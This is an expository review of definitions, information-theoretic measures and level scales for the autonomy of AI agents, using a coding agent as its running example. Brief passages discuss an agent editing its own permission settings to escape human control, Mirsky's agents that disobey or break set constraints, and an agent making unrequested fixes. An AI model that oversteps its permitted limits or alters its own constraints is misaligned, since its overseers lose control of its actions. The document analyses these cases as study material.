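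Training differs from evolution in that it adjusts the same weights that the coding agent later uses, whereas no individual beetle learned its routine. A robot vacuum cleaner that mapped a house and then stopped learning would still have learned its map from experience. But if the manufacturer copied that map into ten thousand new cleaners, the map would be built into each of them, and a language model in use is also one of many copies.

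A model with frozen weights can use what it finds out while running. Suppose the coding agent tries a common command for running tests, the command fails, and the agent finds the right one in the project's documentation. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* says that an autonomous agent should learn what it can to compensate for partial or incorrect prior knowledge, and the coding agent has done that without a change to its weights. The dung beetle, by contrast, never notices that its ball is missing. The agent's correction lasts only while it remains in the conversation, unless the harness saves it, so the agent may make the same mistake next week. Neither edition explains how to weigh an hour of this learning against everything that came from pretraining, so the definition doesn't settle how autonomous the agent is.

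### Independence from the operator

Poole and Mackworth use "autonomous" in its more familiar sense, for an agent that acts in the world without human intervention. They also describe semi-autonomous agents, which act with a human in the loop who may supply information about the world and carry out the task. In Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, autonomy also mainly means acting without human intervention.

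Engineers have used the word "autonomous" very broadly. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal*, found that some writers would count even a remotely controlled Mars explorer as an autonomous agent. Rodney Brooks used the term for robots that carried their own power and computers and so needed no tether. Rolf Pfeifer set a stricter standard, wanting autonomous agents to work "without human intervention, supervision, or instruction". Ruling out instruction would exclude a coding agent, which ordinarily waits for a request. Other roboticists objected that a robot can hardly be autonomous if the experimenter largely dictates its behaviour, which is similar to Russell and Norvig's concern about the designer.

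This kind of independence can have degrees. An operator may intervene every few seconds or once a month, and may have to approve every action or only the risky ones. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels by the user's role. The degree depends on how people have set up the system as well as on what it can do. For example, switching Claude Code from Manual mode to Auto mode makes it more independent without changing the model.

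Independence from the operator is also a poor measure of ability. Even a thermostat is more independent than a coding agent in Manual mode. Froese and colleagues complain that many artificial agents, and all organisms, meet this sort of requirement almost trivially.

### Independence from the environment

Some researchers study a system's independence from its whole environment, not just from an operator. In biology, *The theory of increasing autonomy in evolution* (Rosslenbroich, 2009) proposes that the major innovations in evolution increased the autonomy of organisms, in the sense of "emancipation from the environment". *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* (Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues, 2008) tried to measure this kind of independence. It called its measure tentative and remarked that quantitative measures of autonomy were surprisingly rare for such a basic concept.

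The measure uses entropy, written H, which is the uncertainty about something in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among n equally likely possibilities has an entropy of log₂ n bits. Let Xₜ be the state of the system at time t, and let E be the history of its environment up to that time. The first measure that Bertschinger and colleagues propose is the conditional mutual information between successive states of the system, given that history. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it as a difference between two entropies, which in this notation is:

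A = I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ | E) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | E) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, E)

The first entropy is an observer's uncertainty about the system's next state, given the environment's history. The second is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows the system's current state. A is therefore how much the current state adds to a prediction. A machine that tosses a fair coin at every step is unpredictable but scores zero, because the last toss doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

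Suppose a clock has 12 states, one for each hour, and its surroundings don't affect it. The observer doesn't know what time it was set to, so all 12 states are equally likely. Knowing the room's history doesn't help the observer predict the clock, so the first entropy is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. If the observer then sees that the clock shows 4, it is certain to show 5 next, so the second entropy is zero and the clock's score is about 3.58 bits.

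A simple thermostat turns the heater on if the latest reading is below 20°C, and off otherwise. An observer who knows the temperature can predict the heater's next state exactly, without looking at the heater, so both entropies and the score are zero.

Russell and Norvig used the clock as an example of a system that lacks autonomy, because its behaviour takes no account of what happens around it. It scores well on the information-theoretic measure for the same reason. A system that depends heavily on experience, by contrast, can score zero. For example, a learning robot might leave the factory in a known state and never act at random. An observer with the complete history of the robot's environment, including everything the robot perceived, could work out what it has learned and what it will do next. The robot's current state would add nothing to the prediction, so A would be zero however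 much the robot had learned.

### When the system and its environment affect each other

Bertschinger and colleagues say that A works well when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't act in combination. A coding agent does influence its environment. For example, it might write a plan to a file and then follow the plan. The file is part of the environment, so an observer who has read it can predict the agent's next step without knowing anything about the agent's current state. Under A, the step would count as the environment's, even though the agent wrote the file.

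When a system fully controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend ignoring the environment's history and simply measuring how much the current state reveals about the next one:

A* = I(Xₜ₊₁; Xₜ)

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, use both measures in a proposed method for finding biological individuals, such as cells, organisms and colonies, without assuming in advance where each one ends. They also define non-closure, nC = I(Xₜ₊₁; E | Xₜ), which is the new information that flows into the system from its environment. The quantities satisfy the equation

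A* + nC = A + I(Xₜ₊₁; E)

because each side equals the total information that the system and environment together provide about the system's next state.

The table gives the values for four simple systems, in bits, calculated using only the latest state of the environment. The thermostat's heater is on half the time and switches on or off after one reading in ten. The lamp has a button that switches it between on and off, and someone presses the button at random in half of the time steps.

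| System | A | A* | nC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock with 12 states | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 0 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Lamp with a push button | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin-tossing machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The thermostat has a positive A* because the heater usually stays in the same state from one reading to the next. This happens only because the room's temperature changes slowly, so the regularity that A* measures in the thermostat comes from the room.

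The lamp is difficult for both measures. Neither its current state nor the button alone helps predict whether it will be on at the next step, but together they determine the answer. The lamp's autonomy is one bit under A and zero under A*. Bertschinger and colleagues accept that in such cases causation can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

A can also mislead when a system and its environment share a history. Suppose two clocks on the same wall show the same time, and the second counts as part of the first one's environment. An observer can predict the first clock by looking at the second, so the first clock's A falls from 3.58 bits to zero, even though neither clock affects the other. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure for cases where the investigator knows what affects what. Causal measures involve intervening on a system instead of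 only watching it. If someone sets the first clock to each hour in turn, regardless of what the second one shows, the first clock's next state follows from its own setting, and the causal measure is 3.58 bits.

### Memory, size and boundaries

Many thermostats turn the heater on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Suppose that one turns it on below 18°C and off above 20°C, and leaves it as it is in between. Suppose also that the room is in the middle range half the time, and that the heater is then equally likely to be on or off, whatever the exact reading. If the observer has only the latest reading, the thermostat's A is 0.5 bits. With a longer history, the observer can look for the last reading outside the range and work out whether the heater is on, so A falls towards zero.

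In the middle range, the thermostat has a memory of an earlier temperature. Bertschinger (2009), a research summary, reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory. Albantakis asks whether memory of the environment should count towards a system's autonomy. One could say that a system that acts on its memories depends less on its present surroundings, or that its surroundings still control it after a delay. The measure doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the answer depends on how much history the observer includes.

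Albantakis compared this and many other measures on small neural networks that had evolved in simulation to solve a navigation task. The networks succeeded at the same task with different internal wiring, which made it possible to separate what an agent does from how it does it. Albantakis notes that the values of information-theoretic measures estimated from observed behaviour also depend on the environments in which the agent is tested, so they are not intrinsic properties of the agent. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010) proposes a related quantity, G-autonomy, defined as the extent to which a variable's past helps to predict its future, compared with predictions from the past of external variables.

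The score also depends on how many states a system has. A clock that moves once a minute has 720 states in its 12-hour cycle and scores 9.49 bits, but few people would say that adding a minute hand makes a clock more autonomous.

Measured autonomy also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Krakauer and colleagues show that A and A* never decrease when the system is expanded to include more of its environment. The simple thermostat alone has an A of zero, but treating it and the 12-state clock as one system gives an A of 3.58 bits. Krakauer and colleagues partly guard against this by looking for a fall in non-closure as well as a rise in autonomy. Adding the clock leaves non-closure at 0.47 bits, so the pair fails this additional test.

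A coding agent's score depends heavily on where the boundary of the system is drawn. If the system consists only of the frozen weights, it has a single state and scores zero. If it also includes the harness and its record of the conversation, it has a huge number of possible states and could score very highly. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge this sort of difficulty, describing the distinction between system and environment as only "seemingly innocent".

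### Independence in goals

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, base autonomy on where a system's goals come from. They define three kinds of thing, each a special case of the one before:

- an object has a set of actions it is capable of and a set of attributes, or perceivable features
- an agent is an object with at least one goal, meaning a state of affairs to achieve
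- an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can lead it to adopt goals

Their agents, unlike the textbook kind, don't have to perceive anything. A cup on a table is an object, but when someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. A rock becomes an agent when a camper uses it to hammer in tent pegs. Agency in this sense can be temporary and can depend on the observer. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of lemon tea may regard it as a customer's agent and leave it, or as an object and clear it away.

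A coffee cup gets its goal from the person drinking from it, and a program gets its goals from a programmer. Luck and d'Inverno argue that this chain must end with agents that generate their own goals, and they call these agents autonomous. A motivation such as greed can lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank, but it isn't itself a state of affairs to achieve.

Luck and d'Inverno also imagine a factory robot with motivations they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Normally it forms goals of attaching tyres to cars, but it may form the goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat. They call the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment and nobody imposes them.

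Luck and d'Inverno write that autonomy "either exists or it does not", since an agent either has a motivation or has none. They contrast their view with that of Covrigaru and Lindsay, who in 1991 described properties that make a system autonomous to some degree, including its robustness and the number and type of its goals.

Under this definition, the robot may need very little to count as autonomous. Presumably its designer gave it all three motivations, and a programmer could produce the same behaviour with a rule that changes the current goal to recharging whenever the battery falls below 20%. If that rule counts as a motivation, most robot vacuum cleaners are autonomous agents. If it doesn't, the definition needs to explain how a motivation differs from a rule, and it doesn't. Luck and d'Inverno leave open how motivations generate goals and call it a difficult issue. Even if the robot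 has motivations, it may have no independence from its designer in Russell and Norvig's sense, because it need not learn anything.

A coding agent sets itself many smaller goals, such as finding the file that contains an error, but it derives them from the user's request. Poole and Mackworth observe that an agent can sometimes acquire goals while it is running. The coding agent does so every time a user types something, but it gets the goal from the user rather than generating it. Luck and d'Inverno say that software agents adopt their users' goals, and that whether such agents are autonomous depends on whether they can function independently of those users and modify their goals as circumstances change.

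Suppose the agent notices a security flaw while fixing the tests and repairs it without being asked. As with the robot's battery, it is hard to tell whether the agent has a goal of its own, because the repair might equally follow from a general instruction to write safe code or from training that rewarded safe code.

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe later distinguished two forms of autonomy in *Autonomy: Variable and Generative*. Generative autonomy is the ability to generate one's own goals, and they still treat it as absolute. Variable autonomy comes in degrees, and they use it to discuss how to design and control agents.

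### What it could mean to be more autonomous

There is a good case for an all-or-nothing notion of autonomy in biology. The biologist Francisco Varela and his colleagues studied autopoiesis, in which a network of processes continually regenerates itself and makes itself a distinct unit. A living cell does this by producing its own parts, including its membrane. According to Froese and colleagues, Varela held that a system cannot be partly autopoietic. This is plausible, since a cell that failed to replace one essential part would eventually break down, however well it replaced the others.

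On this view, a bacterium differs in kind from a robot, which stays in one piece whether or not it is running. A single scale from thermostats through robots to animals would miss that difference. But this definition excludes nearly every artificial agent, so it can't help compare two coding agents. Some researchers also dispute that a biological definition has to be all-or-nothing. Mark Bickhard calls a system autonomous if it actively contributes to its own persistence, and says these contributions vary in kind and degree. For example, a robot that goes to its charger when its battery is low contributes to its own persistence to some degree.

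A threshold is also compatible with degrees. Water freezes at a particular temperature, but some ice is colder than other ice. Similarly, Luck and d'Inverno could be right that there is a line, and autonomy could still vary among the systems above it. Two systems could both have motivations, for example, while one is much better at revising its goals.

Froese and colleagues suggest a possible ranking of autonomy, from negative feedback through homeostasis (the ability to keep internal conditions steady) to autopoiesis. This would be an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the steps but not the distances between them. The steps could be numbered 1, 2 and 50 just as well as 1, 2 and 3, so it would be meaningless to average them or call one twice as high as another. Froese and colleagues add that the terms need more precise definitions before anyone can use the ranking to measure autonomy.

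The information-theoretic measure A has a unit and a zero. Two independent 12-state clocks together score 7.17 bits, exactly twice as much as one. That is correct for information, but it doesn't follow that two clocks have twice the autonomy.

Russell and Norvig's phrase "to the extent that" also suggests a quantity, but they give no unit for measuring it. They do give a zero, which is an agent that runs entirely from its designer's table. Under their definition, a vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to collect is more autonomous than an otherwise identical one that doesn't. It is much harder to say whether that cleaner is more autonomous than a chess program that learns from its games.

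Froese and colleagues agree with Boden's 1996 view that autonomy "has several dimensions, and many gradations". The four senses give one possible set of dimensions. In the table, the entries for the clock and the simple thermostat follow from the definitions and calculations above, while the others depend more on judgement.

| System | From the designer | From the operator | From the environment | In goals |
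| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock with 12 states | None | High | 3.58 bits | None |
| Simple thermostat | None | High | 0 bits | None |
| Factory robot | None unless it learns | High | Not calculated | Yes, if its rules count as motivations |
| Coding agent, Manual mode | Disputed | Low | Depends on the boundary | Probably none |
| Coding agent, Auto mode | Disputed | Fairly high | Depends on the boundary | Probably none |

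If autonomy has several dimensions, one system is clearly more autonomous than another when it is higher on at least one dimension and no lower on any. By this rule the clock is more autonomous than the thermostat, which is a reason to doubt that all four dimensions belong in a single concept. The rule also can't rank many pairs. For example, the clock is more independent of its operator than a coding agent in Manual mode, but the coding agent is arguably more independent of its designer. Weighting the dimensions would give each system a single score, but the coding agent would rank first if learning had a heavy weight, and the clock would if running unattended did. None of the definitions specifies which weights to use.

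Comparisons are easier when two systems differ in only one respect. A coding agent in Auto mode is more independent of its operator than the same agent in Manual mode, and the two can be otherwise identical, so it is reasonable to call the agent more autonomous in Auto mode. But if a new version of the agent kept what it learned between sessions and also asked for approval more often, it would be more independent of its designer and less independent of its operator. Whether it was more autonomous overall would depend on how much weight each kind of independence was given.

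## Scales and profiles for classifying an agent's autonomy

Most scales of autonomy rank a system by its independence from the operator and leave the other senses of the word aside. The best-known early one comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. They wanted to describe how a person and a computer could share a decision. In the form that later researchers usually quote, their scale has ten levels:

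1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
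9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

Different parts of the scale rank different things. Up to level 4, the computer gives more and more specific advice but never acts. If the person doesn't answer, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts without permission, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out.

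*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For example, an air traffic control system might collect radar data with no human help while a controller makes every decision. Such a system has a separate level for each stage, and averaging the four would hide the fact that a person still makes the decisions.

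The most familiar scale today is the six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, defined by the engineering society SAE International. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4, the car still drives itself only in certain conditions, but it can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. Level 5 removes the restriction to certain conditions.

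SAE advises against calling any of these cars "autonomous" because autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system follows its programming and its user's commands. SAE also objects that people use the word for cars that aren't self-sufficient because they depend on outside communication. It adds that a higher number doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated system.

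### Scales for AI agents

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang rank agents by the role the developer designed the user to play. They illustrate the five roles using the same model, tools and request. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and the agent can browse the web, run code and write documents.

- Operator (level 1): the user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request.
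- Collaborator (level 2): the user and the agent edit a plan and divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Consultant (level 3): the agent plans and does the work but asks for advice. The user can request changes but may have no way to take control.
- Approver (level 4): the agent turns to the user only when it needs a password, consent to a consequential action, or help with an obstacle it can't get past.
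- Observer (level 5): the agent makes every decision, and the user can only read its logs or press an emergency off-switch.

Lassiter and Bent compare Feng's scale with two others. Morris and colleagues (2023) rank the AI's role instead of the user's, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Confusingly, both scales include a "consultant", which is the AI at level 2 on Morris's scale and the user at level 3 on Feng's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a simpler scale with four levels, in which the system only makes recommendations, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement.

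Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much of a program's flow the model controls. The lowest level is a program that only prints the model's output. The second is a router, in which the model picks one of two fixed paths. At the third level, the model chooses a tool and its inputs. The fourth is the multi-step agent, in which the model also decides whether to continue, so people control only which functions exist. The highest level is the fully autonomous agent, in which the model writes new code and the program runs it.

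The top level doesn't clearly continue the series. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate it with two commands, one to write code from the user's request and one to run it. There is no loop, so this program could write a single script, run it and stop, while their multi-step agent could keep working for weeks. The scale ranks the program higher, although it has more freedom than the agent only over what it does, and less over how long it keeps going.

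In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) extends the vehicle levels to artificial agents and looks at how an agent shares decisions with a human teammate. A factory arm that repeats fixed motions without sensing anything is at level 0. A grammar checker that suggests corrections is at level 1, and a robot vacuum cleaner that needs help with new obstacles is at level 2. From level 3, the agent can decide when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A level 4 agent works continuously within set constraints, and a person can override it. A level 5 agent needs no oversight under any conditions.

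Mirsky asks when an agent should disobey, as a guide dog does when its handler tells it to walk in front of a car. Disobeying means ignoring an instruction at level 2, but breaking a constraint at level 4. For example, a warehouse robot might leave its fenced area to carry explosives away from a fire. It isn't always clear which level a system belongs to. Mirsky puts grammar checkers at level 1 even when they correct errors without asking, although the definition of that level describes a checker that changes nothing without approval.

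### Capability and permission

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, which a developer can make separately from capability, so a more capable system doesn't necessarily belong higher on these scales. The same research agent could work at any of their five levels, and a program that can only use a calculator might be highly autonomous if it processes figures all day with nobody watching. They see good reasons to keep a capable agent at a low level, for example when mistakes have serious consequences or when the user is trying to learn a skill.

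In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil use one scale for a system's possible autonomy, meaning what it can do unaided, and another for its permitted autonomy, meaning what an organisation allows it to do unaided. They compare an AI agent to an employee who can do a job but still needs a manager's approval.

| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) |
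| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning when called | Carries out a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, and people act on it |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person defines | Carries out several steps under supervision |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each step |
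| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts | Makes and carries out decisions within policies that people set in advance |

A reviewer first assesses the system's capability, which sets an upper limit on its permission. A system at C3, for example, can have at most A3. The reviewer then considers how much harm the system could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and who would be accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

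One ExxonMobil system repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling. When a user asks, it finds the gaps, reads the logs for the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4, although each of its agents is only C3, because together the agents can plan and complete the work from a goal. They give it only A3 permission, since an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data. Another system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but has only A2 permission, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

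These cases are evidence that a company can apply the two scales, but not that the scales prevent accidents. Zheng and colleagues leave it to future work to examine how much reviewers' judgements vary.

The upper limit on permission is also doubtful. A thermostat would reach C1 at best, so it could have at most A1, where a person has to start every task. Yet thermostats run unattended for years, and nobody thinks this is reckless. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope, which the limit seems to rule out. The order of the two lowest permission levels is also odd, because a system at A1 can carry out a task but one at A2 can only give advice.

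Capability and autonomy are harder to separate in a test than in a definition. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. Otherwise it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, as at level 4, and then with more and more help until it passes. Its level depends on the least help it needs to pass.

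Suppose a coding agent fixes 70% of a set of bugs alone and 85% when a user can approve or reject its actions. The agent is at level 5 if the pass mark is 60% and at level 4 if it is 80%, even though its design is the same. A better model might reach level 5 with either pass mark. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs, which depends partly on its capability, whereas Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it work without a user.

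They suggest that government agencies, nonprofits or companies could use such tests to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate. Developers could use certificates to plan systems with several agents. If every agent were at level 1, for example, they would all wait for someone to give them work.

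A developer's choice of level also has to hold while the agent is running. Mitchell and colleagues warn that complete freedom to write and run code could let a system override human control. For instance, if an agent could edit its own permission settings, only its capabilities would limit its autonomy. Capability and permission stay separate only if the agent cannot, or at least does not, change its limits.

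### The coding agent on each scale

The table shows roughly where the coding agent falls on each scale in Manual mode (approval prompts on) and Auto mode (most approval prompts off). Zheng and colleagues put advanced coding agents at C4. The other entries come from applying each scale's wording to the agent.

| Scale | What it ranks | Manual mode | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1–10 | How person and computer share a decision | 5 | 7 |
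| OECD, four levels | Human involvement in each action | Second | Third |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | The user's role | Between 1 and 3 | 4 |
| Mirsky, 0–5 | Decisions made without a teammate | 1 | 3 or 4 |
| Mitchell and colleagues, five levels | The model's control of program flow | Top | Top |
| Zheng and colleagues, capability | What the system can do | C4 | C4 |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission | What it may do | A3 | A3 or A4 |

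The first two scales are the easiest to apply because both have one level for a system that needs approval to act and another for one that acts without it. The four-stage model is more detailed. The agent analyses error messages and carries out the edits whether approval prompts are on or off, so turning them off mainly affects the third stage, choosing an action.

Feng's scale is harder to apply because each level combines several features. Zheng and colleagues' summary of level 1 includes approval before actions, which fits Manual mode. But at level 1 the user also does the long-term planning, whereas the coding agent makes its own plans, as at level 3. Feng calls the user at level 4 an "approver", but that user approves only consequential actions. Auto mode fits level 4 fairly well. It falls short of level 5 because the user can still send the agent a message or change the mode.

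Mirsky's scale has a similar problem at the upper end. In Auto mode, the agent stops when it needs information from the user, which suggests level 3, but the user can also override it, which suggests level 4.

The agent's level on Mitchell's scale is the same in both modes, since it writes and runs new code in each. The level matters because Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop systems at the top one. Read literally, their table puts a coding agent there even if it runs only a short test script and a person approves every command. Their text defines a fully autonomous system more narrowly, as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, an agent whose approval rules hold is not fully autonomous, even though it matches the example in the table.

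Zheng's permission level may not change either. At A3, a system can act without explicit approval if a person can reverse the action, and Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible when it saves them in a version-control system. If the agent may also run commands that can't be reversed, such as deleting a customer database, without supervision, it is at A4.

A level number means little unless the scale is named. A level 5 system waits for approval on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but never does on Feng's. A user who wants to know whether the coding agent will ask before changing a file needs a scale whose levels depend on the approval settings. Someone deciding whether to let it attempt a difficult job may care more about a capability rating.

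### Objections to a single scale

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, rejected levels of autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It concluded that levels focus designers' attention on the computer instead of on how it and its operator work together. An article in the defence publication War on the Rocks says the board also rejected levels because the ones people propose "rarely agree".

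The board instead recommended a framework with three facets, according to ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012). The first, the "cognitive echelon", concerns whose decisions the machine supports, from the operator of one vehicle to the commander of a mission. The second, the mission timeline, covers how responsibilities change between phases such as take-off and surveillance. The third covers the trade-offs in designing the whole system of people and machines.

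The report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). The first myth is that autonomy has a single dimension. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, from self-directedness, the freedom from outside control. A coding agent in Manual mode may be able to fix the tests alone but not be allowed to, while a weaker agent in Auto mode may be allowed to but lack the ability. One number can't describe both differences, and Zheng and colleagues' two scales separate them in much the same way.

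The second myth is that autonomy has clearly separated levels. The coding agent is evidence against this too. Even in Manual mode it reads files without asking, so on Sheridan and Verplank's scale it is at about level 7 for reading and level 5 for editing. A level therefore applies to one kind of action by an agent, and giving the whole agent a single level ignores some of what it does.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object to using levels of autonomy to divide tasks between people and machines, and propose designing systems around how the two depend on each other. When an agent is fixing failing tests, for instance, the user may know which test matters most, while the agent knows what it has already tried. The result depends partly on whether they can share this information, which a scale of independence doesn't measure.

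Scales also tend to suggest that moving up a level is progress. An article in Technology and Society on the SAE levels argues that a scheme is a poor roadmap if it points in one direction without addressing whether the destination is desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise call it a myth that full autonomy is always desirable.

The main reply is that the levels are useful in practice even if nobody knows how far apart they are. Zheng and colleagues point out that lawyers and risk managers, as well as engineers, review AI systems in large companies, and that reviewers may ignore a framework they find too complicated. They chose five levels as a compromise between detail and ease of use, and accept that another company might merge some or add more. Under their scheme, a team that applies for A3 knows that it must arrange for supervision or a way to undo mistakes, and at A4 it must settle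 the goals and limits in advance.

This defence works well for a scale whose levels lead to different decisions, but less well for one meant to measure a system's overall autonomy. The board's complaint about teamwork also still applies, since a reviewer could give a system the right level even if its interface made supervision almost impossible. Feng and colleagues worry about a related problem at level 4, where a bored user may approve everything without reading it.

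### Profiles

A profile rates a system on several dimensions and keeps the ratings separate. Two papers from 2023 established this approach for AI agents. One of them, OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes agentic systems as ones that can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision. It lists four components of agenticness: the complexity of the goals, the complexity of the environment, adaptability and independent execution. In a talk for OpenAI's forum, Shavit said that there was no binary fact about whether a system such as GPT-4 is an agent. On this view, a car with level 3 automation is more agentic than an ordinary car because it needs less supervision to drive along a highway.

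Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, chose four partly different characteristics:

- underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without human intervention
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective
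- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period

A coding agent told to "fix the failing tests" has to work out the method itself, so it scores high on underspecification. Turning off its approval prompts makes its impact more direct and leaves the other three properties largely unchanged. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses the same four properties to characterise the systems it covers, which have a combination of them "to some significant degree". A survey has to include or exclude each system, so it needs some threshold even when the properties are graded.

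Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy is roughly how much the agent can affect its environment, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. The journal *Nature* published the framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. Their autonomy levels, adapted from SAE's, run from a system that can do a single task without direct oversight to one that can do every task without oversight. They rate four systems, and the AI vendor OwnYourAI reproduces the ratings as follows:

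| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A commentary on the paper, *The age of agents*, attributes the difference between ChatGPT and Claude to tools and access rather than to intelligence. The table can't establish this, because the two systems also use different models. Rating the same model with and without tools would be a fairer comparison.

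Some of the ratings are hard to check. Lassiter and Bent point out that the generality levels depend on which tasks an agent has "mastered", but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't define mastery. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also base goal complexity partly on classes from the theory of computation. They associate the lower levels with P, the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the problem's size, and higher levels with NP, the problems for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. These classes describe how difficulty grows with a problem's size, not how difficult it is to win one game on a standard Go board or fix one program, so they give a reviewer little help in rating a particular goal.

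Bent uses five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping track of the situation consistently over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Each has three levels: threshold, intermediate and advanced. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for interaction and goals, intermediate for temporal coherence and autonomy, and weakest on learning. A personal assistant built on a language model is intermediate on everything except learning, where it is at the threshold.

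Bent also rates characters that a language model controls in a simulated town, and an imaginary system that does scientific research on its own. The characters match or exceed the personal assistant on every dimension, and the research system matches or exceeds the characters. All four of Bent's examples therefore fall in a single order, from the vacuum cleaner to the research system, so they illustrate the dimensions but don't show why more than one is needed. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples make a better case for profiles, because only three of the six possible pairs have a clear order.

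Lassiter and Bent's 2026 survey collects measurements for Bent's five dimensions. For autonomy, they list two ways to measure how often a supervisor has to approve, reverse or correct an agent's work. If hᵢ is 1 when someone intervenes in task i and 0 otherwise, Hᵢ is the number of interventions in that task and Tᵢ is the number of steps, the measures for N tasks are:

intervention rate = (h₁ + … + h_N) / N

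interventions per step = (H₁ + … + H_N) / (T₁ + … + T_N)

Suppose two coding agents each do ten tasks of 20 steps. A supervisor intervenes once in each of four tasks with the first agent, and 12 times in a single task with the second. The first has the higher intervention rate, 0.4 against 0.1, but the second has more interventions per step, 0.06 against 0.02. Which agent counts as more autonomous therefore depends on the measure. Both measures also count approvals as well as corrections, so switching to Manual mode would raise an agent's figures even if it made no more mistakes.

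### Turning a profile into one score

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, Claude with tools is at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension and higher on three, so it is reasonable to call it more agentic. The Waymo car is higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and the two are level on goal complexity, so neither counts as more agentic overall unless the dimensions are weighted.

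The obvious way to get a single score is to multiply each rating by a weight, written w, and add up the results. Since the two systems differ by one level on three of the dimensions, the difference between their scores is:

Waymo's score − Claude's score = w(autonomy) + w(efficacy) − w(generality)

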